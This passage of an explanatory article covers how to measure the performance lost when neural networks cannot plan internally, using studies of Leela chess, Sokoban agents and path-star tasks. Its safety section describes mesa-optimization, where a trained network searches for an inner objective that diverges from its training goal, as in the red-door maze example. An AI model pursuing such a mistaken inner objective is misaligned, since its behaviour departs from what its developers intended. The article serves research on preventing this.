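# How to measure what neural networks lose when they cannot plan internally

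## What is a planning-free network, and why would anyone want to know its cost?

A planning-free network is a neural network that chooses its outputs without first working out future steps internally. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes until the outputs score well on some task. Nobody writes down how the trained network should get from input to output, so researchers have to study the network to find out how it does. For most of the history of artificial intelligence, a separate, hand-written program did the planning by trying out sequences of actions on a model of the world and keeping the best one. Since about 2019, researchers have reported evidence that some networks do part of this planning internally, although no one built a planner into them.

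The *capability cost* of doing without internal planning is the performance lost, or the extra compute needed, when the best planning-free network replaces the best unrestricted network at the same budget. The comparison needs the best network of each kind. A network that has come to depend on planning will do badly if its planning machinery is broken, but we can learn little from that about how well a different network might have learned to play without planning.

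### One chess position

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle that readers can follow without knowing chess strategy. White can sacrifice a knight by moving it to the square g6, where a black pawn can take it. Taking the knight is Black's only reply, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

A network could find the knight move using *heuristics*, rules that judge a move directly from features of the current position. "Never put a knight where a pawn can take it" is a heuristic that gives the wrong answer here. A subtler heuristic, learned from millions of games, might give the right answer by rating a knight jump highly whenever the enemy king is short of squares and a rook is ready to swing across. The network could apply this rule without representing the rook's arrival on h4.

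*Look-ahead* means representing future steps and letting them affect the present choice. Here, it begins when the network represents that later rook move and the representation raises the score of the knight move now. Look-ahead may follow a single line of play. It is one part of *internal planning*, in which a network represents possible future actions, evaluates their consequences (the rook on h4 gives mate) and uses the result to choose its present output. Weighing the knight sacrifice against a quiet alternative takes additional computation. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reserve the word "search" for generating several plans, evaluating the predicted outcome of each and selecting the one with the highest value.

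*External search* does similar work from outside the network. A program puts the knight on g6, calls the network to evaluate the new position, tries Black's reply, calls the network again, and so on. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search. It explores a tree of continuations, visits moves more often if the network rates them highly or they have turned out well so far, and then plays the move with the most visits.

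All of these methods can output the same knight move, so the move alone does not reveal the method. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper on the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, shows a network finding a famous king walk by the grandmaster Nigel Short and labels the position "long-term planning", but heuristics could in principle find the walk too. Some researchers still prefer to define planning by behavior. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a definition should exclude a network that has learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly. They measured three behavioral signs: generalization across a huge space of situations, learning from little data, and improvement with extra thinking time.

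That choice would leave us unable to measure what a network loses without planning, because if planning is defined as good performance on such tests, a planning-free network performs badly by definition. The heuristic emulator is the substitute for planning whose losses we want to measure. The definition therefore has to be based on mechanism. A *planning-free network* does no internal planning on the tasks tested, as shown by checks independent of the method used to prevent it.

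### The safety motive

The main reason for wanting such a network comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a "mesa-optimizer". Training rewards only the network's outputs, so the objective its internal search uses can differ from the one it was trained on. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that searches for red things then gets as much reward as one that searches for doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

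One response is to align the inner objective with the intended one. Another is to keep inner search from arising, which Hubinger and colleagues note might make the first task unnecessary. They discuss several ways to make inner search less likely: training many narrow systems instead of one general system, penalizing running time, withholding memory between steps, or supplying a hard-coded search program so that the network has less need to develop its own. Each may reduce performance. If the loss is small, prevention is a worthwhile precaution. If it is large, developers who accept it will fall behind those who don't, and the proposal is of little practical use.

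The argument applies only to some kinds of internal planning. A network that follows one line of play to its end without considering alternatives plans internally, but it does not search in this sense. Since any network that searches over future actions also plans internally, a network barred from all internal planning loses at least as much as one barred only from such search. Hubinger and colleagues concede that they only assume a link between search and coherent objectives, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such objectives.

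### Does gradient descent favor inner search?

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. If it rarely produces inner planning, networks lose little performance when planning is prevented. Hubinger and colleagues gave two arguments that gradient descent will produce inner search in some settings.

The first is a toy model of where to spend effort. Suppose that an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation and that training can apply $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Training can spend all of this on tuning direct responses, or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that does $x$ bits of search for itself whenever it meets a situation. What remains for tuning has to cover all $N$ situations, while the search applies in full to each one. The best choice is

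$$x^{*}=\operatorname{arg\,max}_{x}\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

In an invented example, $P$ is 1,000 bits, and building 10 bits of search uses 200 of them. With 10 situations, tuning alone supplies 100 bits to each, while the mixture supplies 80 + 10 = 90, so tuning alone does better. With 100 situations, tuning alone supplies 10 bits to each and the mixture supplies 8 + 10 = 18. The mixture does better once $N$ exceeds $f(x)/x$, which is 20 here. If we apply the model to capability cost, it implies that the cost is zero in narrow environments and rises as environments grow more diverse.

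The model's weak point is its assumption, which Hubinger and colleagues state openly, that each situation requires a completely distinct policy. Most chess positions beyond the opening are new, but they share features such as pins, forks and exposed kings, so a heuristic learned in one position is useful in others. Where heuristics carry over in this way, the model overestimates the advantage of search.

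The other argument is that training tends to favor simple solutions, and a search procedure is a short description of a complicated policy. A general method for finding paths through mazes, for example, takes less space to write down than the full list of turns for one long maze.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from 2022, disputes the compression argument on the grounds that description length ignores running time. The shortest sorting program is probably one that shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, but it is far too slow to be useful. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, which the essay illustrates with limits of 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Within those limits, operations used on candidates that the network then discards are unavailable for computing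 a better direct policy, so training is likely to produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

The essay makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, where no shortcut works as well as search. It also allows for other goal-directed mechanisms, such as a controller that, like a thermostat, compares the current state with a target.

Several replies were about the meaning of "search". In the essay, the word means a process that evaluates many candidates before returning one. The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses it for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan. Efficient search in this sense relies on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and evaluates few candidates directly. The essay's author answered that people who solve problems by considering a few dozen possibilities are not very "search-like". Another commenter saw no need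 to choose between pure search and none, and expected a network to learn many heuristics and a much more efficient search that uses them. Commenters and the author also disagreed about simplicity. One side argued that simple behaviors occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training finds them more often. The author replied that gradient descent favors functions with a small norm (roughly, small weights), which need not have short descriptions.

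The argument from compute works well against brute-force enumeration, but much less well against look-ahead along one or two promising lines, which wastes little compute. Such look-ahead counts as internal planning when the network evaluates where the line leads. So even a reader who accepts the essay's conclusion cannot infer that a planning-free network would lose almost no capability.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a later essay, takes a position in between. It compares a network to a grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics developed over years of slower analysis, perhaps with a little calculation. A network that used its $n$ layers for $n$ steps of tree search would probably play worse than one that used them for heuristics, and a network without loops would have to store a new copy of the search step in every layer. The essay therefore predicts a messy stack of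 heuristics with search-like parts. A commenter objected that networks can pack many computations into the same layer, so repeated copies might be worthwhile if search helps on enough tasks. The essay adds that its conclusion would need rethinking for architectures with more recurrence, meaning loops that reuse the same layers.

### Two networks: Leela and the DRC agent

Much of the evidence comes from two systems that differ on just these points.

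Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Its *policy network* takes a board position and outputs a probability for every legal move. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In each layer, units called attention heads move information between the elements of the input, which here are the 64 squares of the board. The network has 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters (weights), about as many as the small version of the 2019 language model GPT-2. A move's score depends only on the last layer's output for two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Each move takes one *forward pass*, which runs each layer once.

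Estimates of how well this network plays on its own vary. Jenner and colleagues point to a bot on the chess site Lichess that used a slightly smaller Leela policy network alone and reached ratings over 2600, far above most amateurs. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, put the 15-layer network itself on Lichess and obtained ratings between about 2100 and 2300, depending on the time limit. They made the bot choose its first five moves partly at random, which may have lowered its rating. Ratings also depend on the opponents. Another chess network, described below, was rated 2299 on Lichess against bots and 2895 against humans.

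The other system plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies are computer-generated in large numbers, and each is a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge and four boxes. In Taufeeque and colleagues' setup, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for each box placed on a target, loses 1 for each box removed from a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

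Guez and colleagues designed the network for this task and called it a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a layer with a memory laid out as a grid, so that each square of the puzzle has its own stored numbers, which the layer updates from those of nearby squares. The standard version stacks three such layers and runs the stack three times before each action. If $i_t$ is the encoded image of the puzzle at step $t$, $s_{t-1}$ the memory left from the previous step and $f$ one run through the stack, then

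$$s_t=f(f(f(s_{t-1},i_t),i_t),i_t).$$

That gives nine layers of sequential computation per action, using three sets of weights, and the memory carries over to the next action. The copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has only 1.29 million parameters. They trained it with *model-free reinforcement learning*, in which the agent acts, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat rewarded actions. The agent never has a simulator to consult or a search program to imitate.

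By the arguments above, the DRC agent is more likely than Leela's network to plan internally. It has loops and memory, and randomly generated Sokoban levels resemble the mazes that the compute-efficiency essay treated as an exception. Leela's network has no loops and plays a game with many reusable patterns. Researchers have still found evidence of look-ahead in both.

### Switching off external search

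One obvious experiment is to switch off a system's search program and record how far its performance falls. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports such figures for Leela. With 400 simulations of tree search per move, Leela reached 2858 Elo in the paper's tournament and solved 99.6% of 10,000 puzzles. Its policy network alone reached 2292 Elo and solved 88.6%. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of 566 points means that the stronger side can expect to take about 96% of the points. For AlphaZero, the DeepMind engine on which Leela was modelled, the ratings were 2470 with search and 1777 for the policy network. The paper describes Leela's network as convolutional, but also says that its exact architecture was unpublished at the time, and the network has the same name, width and depth as the transformer that Jenner and colleagues studied.

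It is tempting to read 566 points as the price of not planning. The trouble starts with how Leela's policy network learned to play. In its training games, as Sandmann and colleagues describe them, tree search chose every move, and the training procedure then pushed the network's probabilities toward the share of visits that the search had given to each move. With $n(a)$ as the number of visits to move $a$ and $p(a)$ as the network's probability for it, the quantity to minimize is

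$$-\sum_a \frac{n(a)}{\sum_b n(b)}\,\log p(a).$$

The network thus learns to output in one pass what the search took many passes to find. It might do so with heuristics that summarize past searches, or it might do some of the looking ahead internally. Both remain possible when the search program is switched off. In the discussion of the 2022 essay, its author reported being confused about this case. The author expected that AlphaZero's policy network does not search, but noted that it is trained to match the outcome of a search.

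An earlier study, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020), shows how much of the benefit of search can pass into a network in this way. It used MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns its own model of a game and runs tree search on that model. MuZero uses search to compute the targets that its policy learns from, to pick actions while it gathers training data, and to pick actions at test time. Hamrick and colleagues removed these uses in different combinations on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a small board. They scored each variant on a scale where 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full system.

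| Full search sets the learning targets | Search picks actions in training | Search picks actions at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no (one step only) | no | no | 46.7% |
| yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| no (one step only) | yes | no | 66.7% |
| yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| yes | yes | yes | 100% |

Agents that searched throughout training but not at test time kept about nine-tenths of the full score. Search at test time gave large gains only in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Even in Sokoban and Go, searching just two steps deep during training gave a reasonable policy. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that search is useful mainly for training the policy. They did not look inside the trained policies, so their experiments could not show what those policies had learned. The 46.7% in the top row doesn't measure a planning-free network either, because that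 variant still used one step of the learned model to compute its targets, and nothing prevented its network from looking ahead internally.

Ruoss and colleagues took the teaching idea much further. They used Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, to produce about 15 billion evaluations of the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games, then trained transformers to predict those evaluations. Their largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans in blitz (fast games), which is grandmaster level. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* contrasts their goal of distilling a search algorithm into a network with the Leela team's goal of optimizing for playing strength.

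An early version of the Ruoss paper was titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The title was accurate in that the model uses no external tree search, though it does evaluate each legal move separately before picking one, which takes roughly 30 forward passes per turn. But there was no evidence for or against search inside the network. A few months later, Jenner and colleagues pointed out that the model resembles Leela's policy network in architecture and strength, and may also have learned to look ahead internally.

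Since these studies, researchers have examined the networks' internals. Jenner and colleagues found that, in some positions, Leela's policy network represents future moves and depends on them for its output. Sandmann and colleagues found that later layers sometimes override the result in favor of safer moves. Taufeeque and colleagues studied the DRC agent, which has no search program to switch off, and found a plan in its memory that drives its actions. They found no sign that it compares rival plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later described the mechanism in terms of individual channels of the network.

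For Leela, the capability loss from removing planning could be larger or smaller than the 566 points. It could be larger because the network that remains still looks ahead. It could be smaller because 400 simulations use up to several hundred times the compute of a single forward pass, and a planning-free network with that much compute per move might recover part of the difference.

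## What number should the experiment report, and on which tasks?

Internal planning can't be switched off the way an external search program can, and three different numbers could each be taken as the measure of its value. In the same network, one of these numbers can be ten times another.

### Reliance, performance gap and compute multiplier

Let $P(\theta)$ be the score of a network with weights $\theta$ on some task, where higher is better. The number that takes the least work to obtain is *reliance*. The experimenter takes a trained network, disables the parts that do the planning, leaves everything else alone and repeats the test. If $\theta^{-}$ is the network with those parts disabled, then

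$$R=P(\theta)-P(\theta^{-}).$$

Reliance is a fact about one network. Capability cost compares the best network of each kind. Let $U(B)$ contain every network that someone could train and run within a budget $B$, and let $F(B)$ contain the planning-free networks among them. The cost in performance, or *performance gap*, is

$$G(B)=\max_{\theta\in U(B)}P(\theta)-\max_{\theta\in F(B)}P(\theta).$$

The cost in compute, or *compute multiplier*, is the smallest factor by which the planning-free network's budget must grow to close that gap:

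$$M(B)=\min\Big\{m\ge 1:\ \max_{\theta\in F(mB)}P(\theta)\ \ge\ \max_{\theta\in U(B)}P(\theta)\Big\}.$$

A multiplier of 1 means that planning-free networks lose nothing. The multiplier is infinite if their performance levels off below that of the best unrestricted network, however much compute they get. Complexity theory gives some reason to expect this when a network's depth is fixed.

The three measures can differ widely. Suppose a Sokoban agent solves 90% of levels, but only 30% once the experimenter disables its planning machinery. A second agent, which had the same budget but learned without planning from the start, solves 84% and would need three times the budget to reach 90%. If these are the best agents of their kinds, reliance is 60 points, the performance gap is 6 points and the multiplier is 3.

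The compute budget has to cover both training and inference, because a network that needs ten times the compute only in training is very different from one that needs ten times the compute for every move. The experimenter also has to decide whether the planning-free network may write out intermediate steps as text before it answers. If it may, it can plan in that text, and the gap could disappear on some tasks.

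In the ideal case the performance gap cannot be negative. Unrestricted networks may plan but don't have to, so every network in $F(B)$ is also in $U(B)$, and the maximum over a larger set is never lower. If an experiment finds that the planning-free network did better, either the unrestricted training missed a network at least that good or the difference is noise. This holds even if a penalty on planning helps a network learn, say by reducing overfitting, because the unrestricted training can use the same penalty.

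If disabling a network's planning removes all of it, the disabled network is in $F(B)$, so the best planning-free network scores at least as well. The performance gap is therefore at most the reliance of the best unrestricted network, and may be much smaller. This limit is not guaranteed if some planning survives.

### What goes into a measured gap

Nobody can search through all possible networks. A real experiment compares one network that trained freely with one whose planning the experimenter tried to prevent. The following breakdown of the result is this reference's own, and later sections use its terms:

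$$\begin{aligned}\text{measured gap}={}&\text{true cost}+\text{collateral damage}\\&+\text{loss from poor tuning of the restricted network}\\&-\text{benefit of residual planning}\\&-\text{loss from poor tuning of the unrestricted network}.\end{aligned}$$

$G(B)$ is the performance a network truly loses when it cannot plan internally. *Collateral damage* is performance lost because the intervention also harms computation other than planning. *Residual planning* is internal planning that survives the intervention or returns afterwards. *Poor tuning* is anything that keeps a network from performing as well as the best of its kind, such as a badly chosen learning rate or too little training. Collateral damage and poor tuning push the restricted network's score below the planning-free ideal, which widens the measured gap between the restricted and unrestricted networks. Residual planning raises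 the restricted network's score, and poor tuning of the unrestricted network lowers the score it is compared with, so both narrow the gap.

Here are three invented experiments, in percentage points of Sokoban levels solved:

| | True cost | Collateral damage | Poor tuning, restricted | Residual planning | Poor tuning, unrestricted | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +2 | +3 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
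| B | 10 | +1 | +1 | −7 | −1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −4 | −2 |

Experiments A and B report the same gap, although planning is worth ten times as much in B. Training runs also differ by chance. Averaging over repeated runs can remove that scatter, but not the errors in the table.

The tuning terms are the easiest to keep small. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) compared ordinary transformers with looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times. They measured loss in nats, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment (the *token*) that came next. Before the main runs, they tried a range of learning rates and batch sizes on each architecture at one model width. Sharing one learning rate across architectures raised each one's loss by less than 0.005 nats. The differences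 they later measured were 0.03 to 0.12 nats, too large for learning rates to explain.

The gap can also turn negative. In a later experiment in the same paper, Schwethelm and colleagues added hyperconnections, parallel channels that carry information from one loop to the next, to the looped models only. At some budgets, the model with two loops then matched or beat the ordinary one. But a looped transformer is almost a special case of an ordinary transformer of the same depth, one with identical weights in some layers, so a win for the looped model suggests that the ordinary one was missing an improvement. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that hyperconnections could be added to the ordinary model too.

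### Turning a loss into compute

For language models, a formula can convert the performance gap into a multiplier. Loss tends to fall with compute $C$ along a curve of the form

$$L(C)=E+kC^{-a},$$

where $E$ is the *irreducible loss*, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, $\ell=L-E$, is the *reducible loss*. If $\ell_U$ and $\ell_F$ are the reducible losses of the unrestricted and the planning-free network at the same budget, and $a$ describes the planning-free network's curve, then

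$$M=\left(\frac{\ell_F}{\ell_U}\right)^{1/a}.$$

For example, if $a$ is 0.05 and preventing planning raises reducible loss from 1.50 to 1.56, the ratio is 1.04. Since $1.04^{20}\approx 2.2$, undoing this 4% rise takes about 2.2 times the compute.

The multiplier is very sensitive to the inputs. If 1.50 and 1.56 were total losses and the irreducible part were 1.00, reducible loss would have risen from 0.50 to 0.56, and the multiplier would be about 9.6. A steeper curve makes the multiplier smaller. Schwethelm and colleagues fitted a law with separate terms for model size (exponent about 0.20) and amount of training text (about 0.37), with an irreducible loss of 1.57 nats. If size and text grow in the best proportion, those values imply that reducible loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.13. Undoing the same 4% rise would then take only 1.35 times the compute. Their fit covers a fifty-fold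 range of fairly small training budgets, and other data would give other exponents.

An experimenter therefore needs planning-free networks at several budgets to find the slope of their curve. If it is flatter than the unrestricted curve, the multiplier grows with scale, and a low multiplier in small models is weak evidence about large ones. For games, where the score is a success rate, there may be no reliable formula for the multiplier, and the experimenter has to find it by training larger planning-free networks until one matches the unrestricted network's score.

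An experiment on planning could report its result in the same form that Schwethelm and colleagues use. Their looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. For a given amount of text, training compute is roughly proportional to the size of an ordinary model, so reusing the weights requires about 1.7 times as much training compute for the same performance. The penalty was smaller when they measured factual knowledge and reading comprehension instead of general loss, and they found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems.

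### Reflex tasks, chess and Sokoban

The choice of task matters at least as much for planning. *Reflex tasks* are at one extreme, because a simple rule gives the best action from the current observation. For example, an agent can balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing in the direction the pole is leaning and falling. The true loss in performance from being unable to plan is then about zero, and residual planning brings no benefit, so only collateral damage and tuning can produce a gap. Reflex tasks can't measure the value of planning, but they are a good control. A restricted agent that gets much worse at balancing poles has lost something other than planning. The damage need not be the same size on a harder task, so the experimenter can't simply subtract it from the gap measured there.

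Tactical chess positions, such as the one with the knight sacrifice, are closer to what the experiment is meant to measure, but the loss can still look small or large depending on the metric. In Ruoss and colleagues' puzzle test, removing Leela's search program lowered its solve rate by 11 percentage points but left about 28 times as many puzzles unsolved. A puzzle with a long solution also doesn't necessarily require planning, since heuristics may find the solution too.

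An experimenter who wants to keep only the puzzles that heuristics get wrong should select them using a planning-free network that isn't part of the experiment. If the experimenter selects the puzzles that the experiment's own planning-free network failed, the gap will be large by construction.

The standard Sokoban levels have a similar problem. They come in unfiltered, medium and hard sets. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that Guez and colleagues made the harder sets by collecting levels that successively better-trained DRC networks could not solve. "Hard" therefore means hard for the kind of network that appears to plan. A level that the DRC agent solves easily could end up in an easy set even if heuristics fail on it. Sorting levels by the length of their shortest solution is fairer, because that length doesn't depend on any network.

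Taufeeque and colleagues show how much the sorting matters. They made the DRC agent wait before its first move, which let it run its network several more times on the same position. Six of these thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and levels with longer solutions benefited more. On the levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have that time, which could make the level unsolvable.

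They also tracked the benefit of eight thinking steps over the course of training. It appeared within the first 70 million steps on both medium and hard levels. It then grew slightly and persisted on hard levels, but slowly declined on medium levels, perhaps because the agent had learned when to take time by itself. An experimenter who tested only medium levels might therefore conclude that planning becomes less useful with training, while hard levels might suggest the opposite. These figures show where more computation helps, but they don't measure what an agent would lose if it couldn't plan, because an agent can plan without extra thinking time.

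### The path-star task

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task in which a network can't find the first step without looking ahead. The task uses a *path-star graph*, which has a start node in the center and $d$ arms leading away from it, each with $l-1$ further nodes. The network receives a shuffled list of the connections, together with the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It must write out the path from start to goal, one node at a time. Each graph has new random node labels, so the network can't rely on memorized paths.

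All arms look alike near the center, so to pick the right first node, the network has to find which arm ends at the goal. The simplest method is to start at the goal and trace the connections back. This is look-ahead, because later steps of the path determine the first one, but it does not involve comparing the arms. After the first node, the rest of the path is trivial because each node has only one onward connection.

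A network that cannot plan can therefore do no better than guess, choosing the right path with probability $1/d$, while a network that plans perfectly is always right. With five arms, the true loss from not planning is 80 percentage points of accuracy, which makes the task a useful counterpart to pole balancing. If a network's accuracy is still above $1/d$ after an intervention meant to remove its planning, the intervention did not remove all of its look-ahead.

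It is difficult to get any network to learn the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs, the networks chose the right arm about $1/d$ of the time. The researchers attribute this failure to the way language models train. A model learning to predict the third node sees the correct second node in its input, so it soon learns to copy the next node from the list of connections. They call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. When they supplied a random first node, most of the networks followed that arm to its end nearly every time.

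Once a network has learned the trick, it can learn more only from predicting the first node. To find that node, it has to trace the path back from the goal, which takes about $l$ operations in a row. With $c$ possible operations at each stage, there are $c^{\,l}$ combinations, and a combination with even one wrong operation does no better than guessing. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that this remaining problem is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones). When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the networks write the path backwards from the goal, so that every step was easy, even small transformers trained from scratch could solve the task.

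This failure can hide the capability loss that the experiment is meant to measure. If both the unrestricted and planning-free networks guess, the measured gap is zero, although the true loss is 80 points. In the breakdown above, the missing 80 points count as a loss from poor tuning of the unrestricted network.

Later work suggests that the failure comes largely from the training setup. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) trained small transformers 11 times on each of several variants of the task, with paths of five nodes counting the start. With shuffled connections, every run failed, even with only two arms. The runs still failed when the models had to predict only the first node, so the cheat cannot be the whole explanation. When the connections of each arm stayed together in order and the start and goal came before the graph, every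 run succeeded, with up to five arms. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) changed the training objective instead. On graphs with five arms of length five, a model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy, while ordinary next-token training failed.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how long the arms can get before networks fail. Each model trained on arms of a single length and had to name only the first node. A small transformer trained from scratch learned the task with three nodes per arm beyond the start, but not with four. The five-node paths in the earlier experiments have four nodes beyond the start, so those networks may have been just past the limit. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning (further training on the task). GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples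 in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off.

Language models can sometimes plan at lengths that they fail to learn when trained on them directly. Models trained on six, seven or eight nodes per arm never beat guessing, but some models trained on shorter arms did beat guessing at those lengths. When Xu and colleagues taught the models to write out the backward trace, the models solved arms of length 20 after only 20 training updates. The rule on whether models may write out their steps can therefore determine whether they succeed on this task.

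Xu and colleagues also correct for guessing, which any comparison across different numbers of arms needs. They rescale accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual formula for this, with $k$ arms, is

$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

An accuracy of 60% is a skill of 0.2 with two arms and 0.5 with five. The paper's headline depths use a more lenient standard, which counts a model as able to plan at a given depth if its skill is reliably above zero, even slightly, for at least one number of arms. This is a sensible test of whether any planning occurs, but it doesn't measure how much performance depends on planning.

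### Averages over mostly easy cases

The score on the path-star task also depends on whether one counts correct nodes or correct whole paths. In a graph with five arms and four nodes to predict, a network that guesses the hard first node and copies the three easy ones gets the first right 20% of the time. It always gets the other three right if it sees the correct earlier nodes. Its average accuracy per node is therefore $(0.2+3)/4=80\%$, but its accuracy on whole paths is 20%.

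The same thing happens whenever a test set consists mostly of easy cases. Suppose 950 of 1,000 chess positions are easy and 50 require planning. Both networks solve 98% of the easy positions. On the hard ones, the unrestricted network solves 80% and the planning-free network 20%. The overall scores are 97.1% and 94.1%, a gap of 3 points, so a reader who sees only these totals will miss the 60-point gap on the positions that require planning.

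In ordinary text the dilution could be much worse. If one token in 200 requires planning, and a planning-free model gives each of those tokens about a seventh of the probability it should, its loss rises by 2 nats on those tokens but by only 0.01 nats on average. The average increase is about as large as the typical error in the curves that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted, so an experiment might well miss it.

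Converting the average gap into compute makes the problem look even smaller. With a reducible loss of 1.50 and the exponent of 0.05 from before, about 14% more compute would make up for 0.01 nats. But the larger model might recover the average by improving slightly on the other 199 tokens, and remain just as bad at the one that needs planning. The compute multiplier can therefore be low for the average even if it is infinite for the hard cases. So the experiment has to report the gap and the multiplier separately for each level of difficulty, together with the share of cases at each level.

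### Where could planning matter in text?

To report results on text this way, we would need to know which tokens depend on planning. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied how far ahead models plan and whether they represent alternatives. They trained transformers with the GPT-3 Small architecture on sentences from an artificial grammar and on path-finding in small random graphs. They trained some models to predict only the next token and others to predict several tokens ahead.

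The method looks for traces of later outputs in the computation that takes place before the first output. This computation consists of up to several hundred thousand numbers, so the researchers trained a second network to compress it into one of 256 codes. They compressed the model's final-layer state at each later output into one of 64 codes. Then they counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information,

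$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is zero if the two codes are unrelated and grows as either becomes a better guide to the other. They compared values only within an experiment, since the absolute size depends on the number of codes.

For the artificial grammar, the early computation carried the most information about the first output and only about a fifth as much about the tenth output after that. Path-finding showed no such decline. When the model had to find two nodes between start and goal, the early computation carried more information about the second than about the first, as you would expect if the model works backwards from the goal. Training on several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

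To look for alternative paths in a model's early computation, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used graphs with two correct paths and at least one decoy that leads elsewhere. When a model gave one correct path, they measured how much they could tell from that computation about the other correct path, relative to the decoy. For models trained on the next token, this ratio was 7.6 on short paths, where the models solved 92% of the graphs, and 1.45 on long paths, where they solved 60%.

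This is weaker evidence that the model weighs alternatives than it may seem. Both correct paths end at the goal and the decoy does not, so a model that traces back from the goal would find both without comparing them. The two ratios are also hard to compare, because the researchers used a code for the whole path on short paths and averaged over single nodes on long ones. Mutual information shows that information about the future is present, not that the model uses it, and the researchers warn against reading it as a direct measure of planning.

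The study does support the claim that the value of planning depends on the task, even when the architecture stays the same. It leaves the question open for ordinary text, where Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested only which parts of the earlier computation are informative about the model's upcoming outputs (mainly the last layers and the most recent tokens). They did not test how far ahead models plan in real text or whether the models keep alternatives.

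Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a novel that presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that draws on the backstory. The novelist has to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a model without such foresight would invent conflicts at random and force a resolution onto them later. Most sentences might still be predictable, so the failure would barely affect average loss, which is also the basis of the myopia gap in studies of myopic training. An experiment on text would have to choose in advance passages that require planning, such as the words that lead up to a rhyme or the opening steps of a proof, and report the loss on them separately.

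## How can one check that a network has stopped planning?

A gap of 4 percentage points may mean that planning helps little or, as in the invented experiment B, that residual planning hides most of a larger loss. One can't tell these cases apart from the two networks' scores.

The experimenter has to test the restricted network for planning directly, because every way of preventing planning may leave some of it behind. Deleting a circuit may leave a second copy intact, and a training penalty may push the plan into a form that the penalty doesn't cover. A network without loops may still look ahead from layer to layer. Training that rewards only immediate results may still produce look-ahead if it happens to improve those results.

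*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete procedure for checking whether a network plans. Bush and colleagues defined planning much as this report defines internal planning, and they tested for each part of their definition in a standard DRC agent that received a symbolic description of the board instead of an image. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels from the unfiltered set. Bush and colleagues wanted to show that planning was present, so an experimenter who wants to show that it is absent has to know what a negative result on each test means.

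### Reading future moves from the agent's memory

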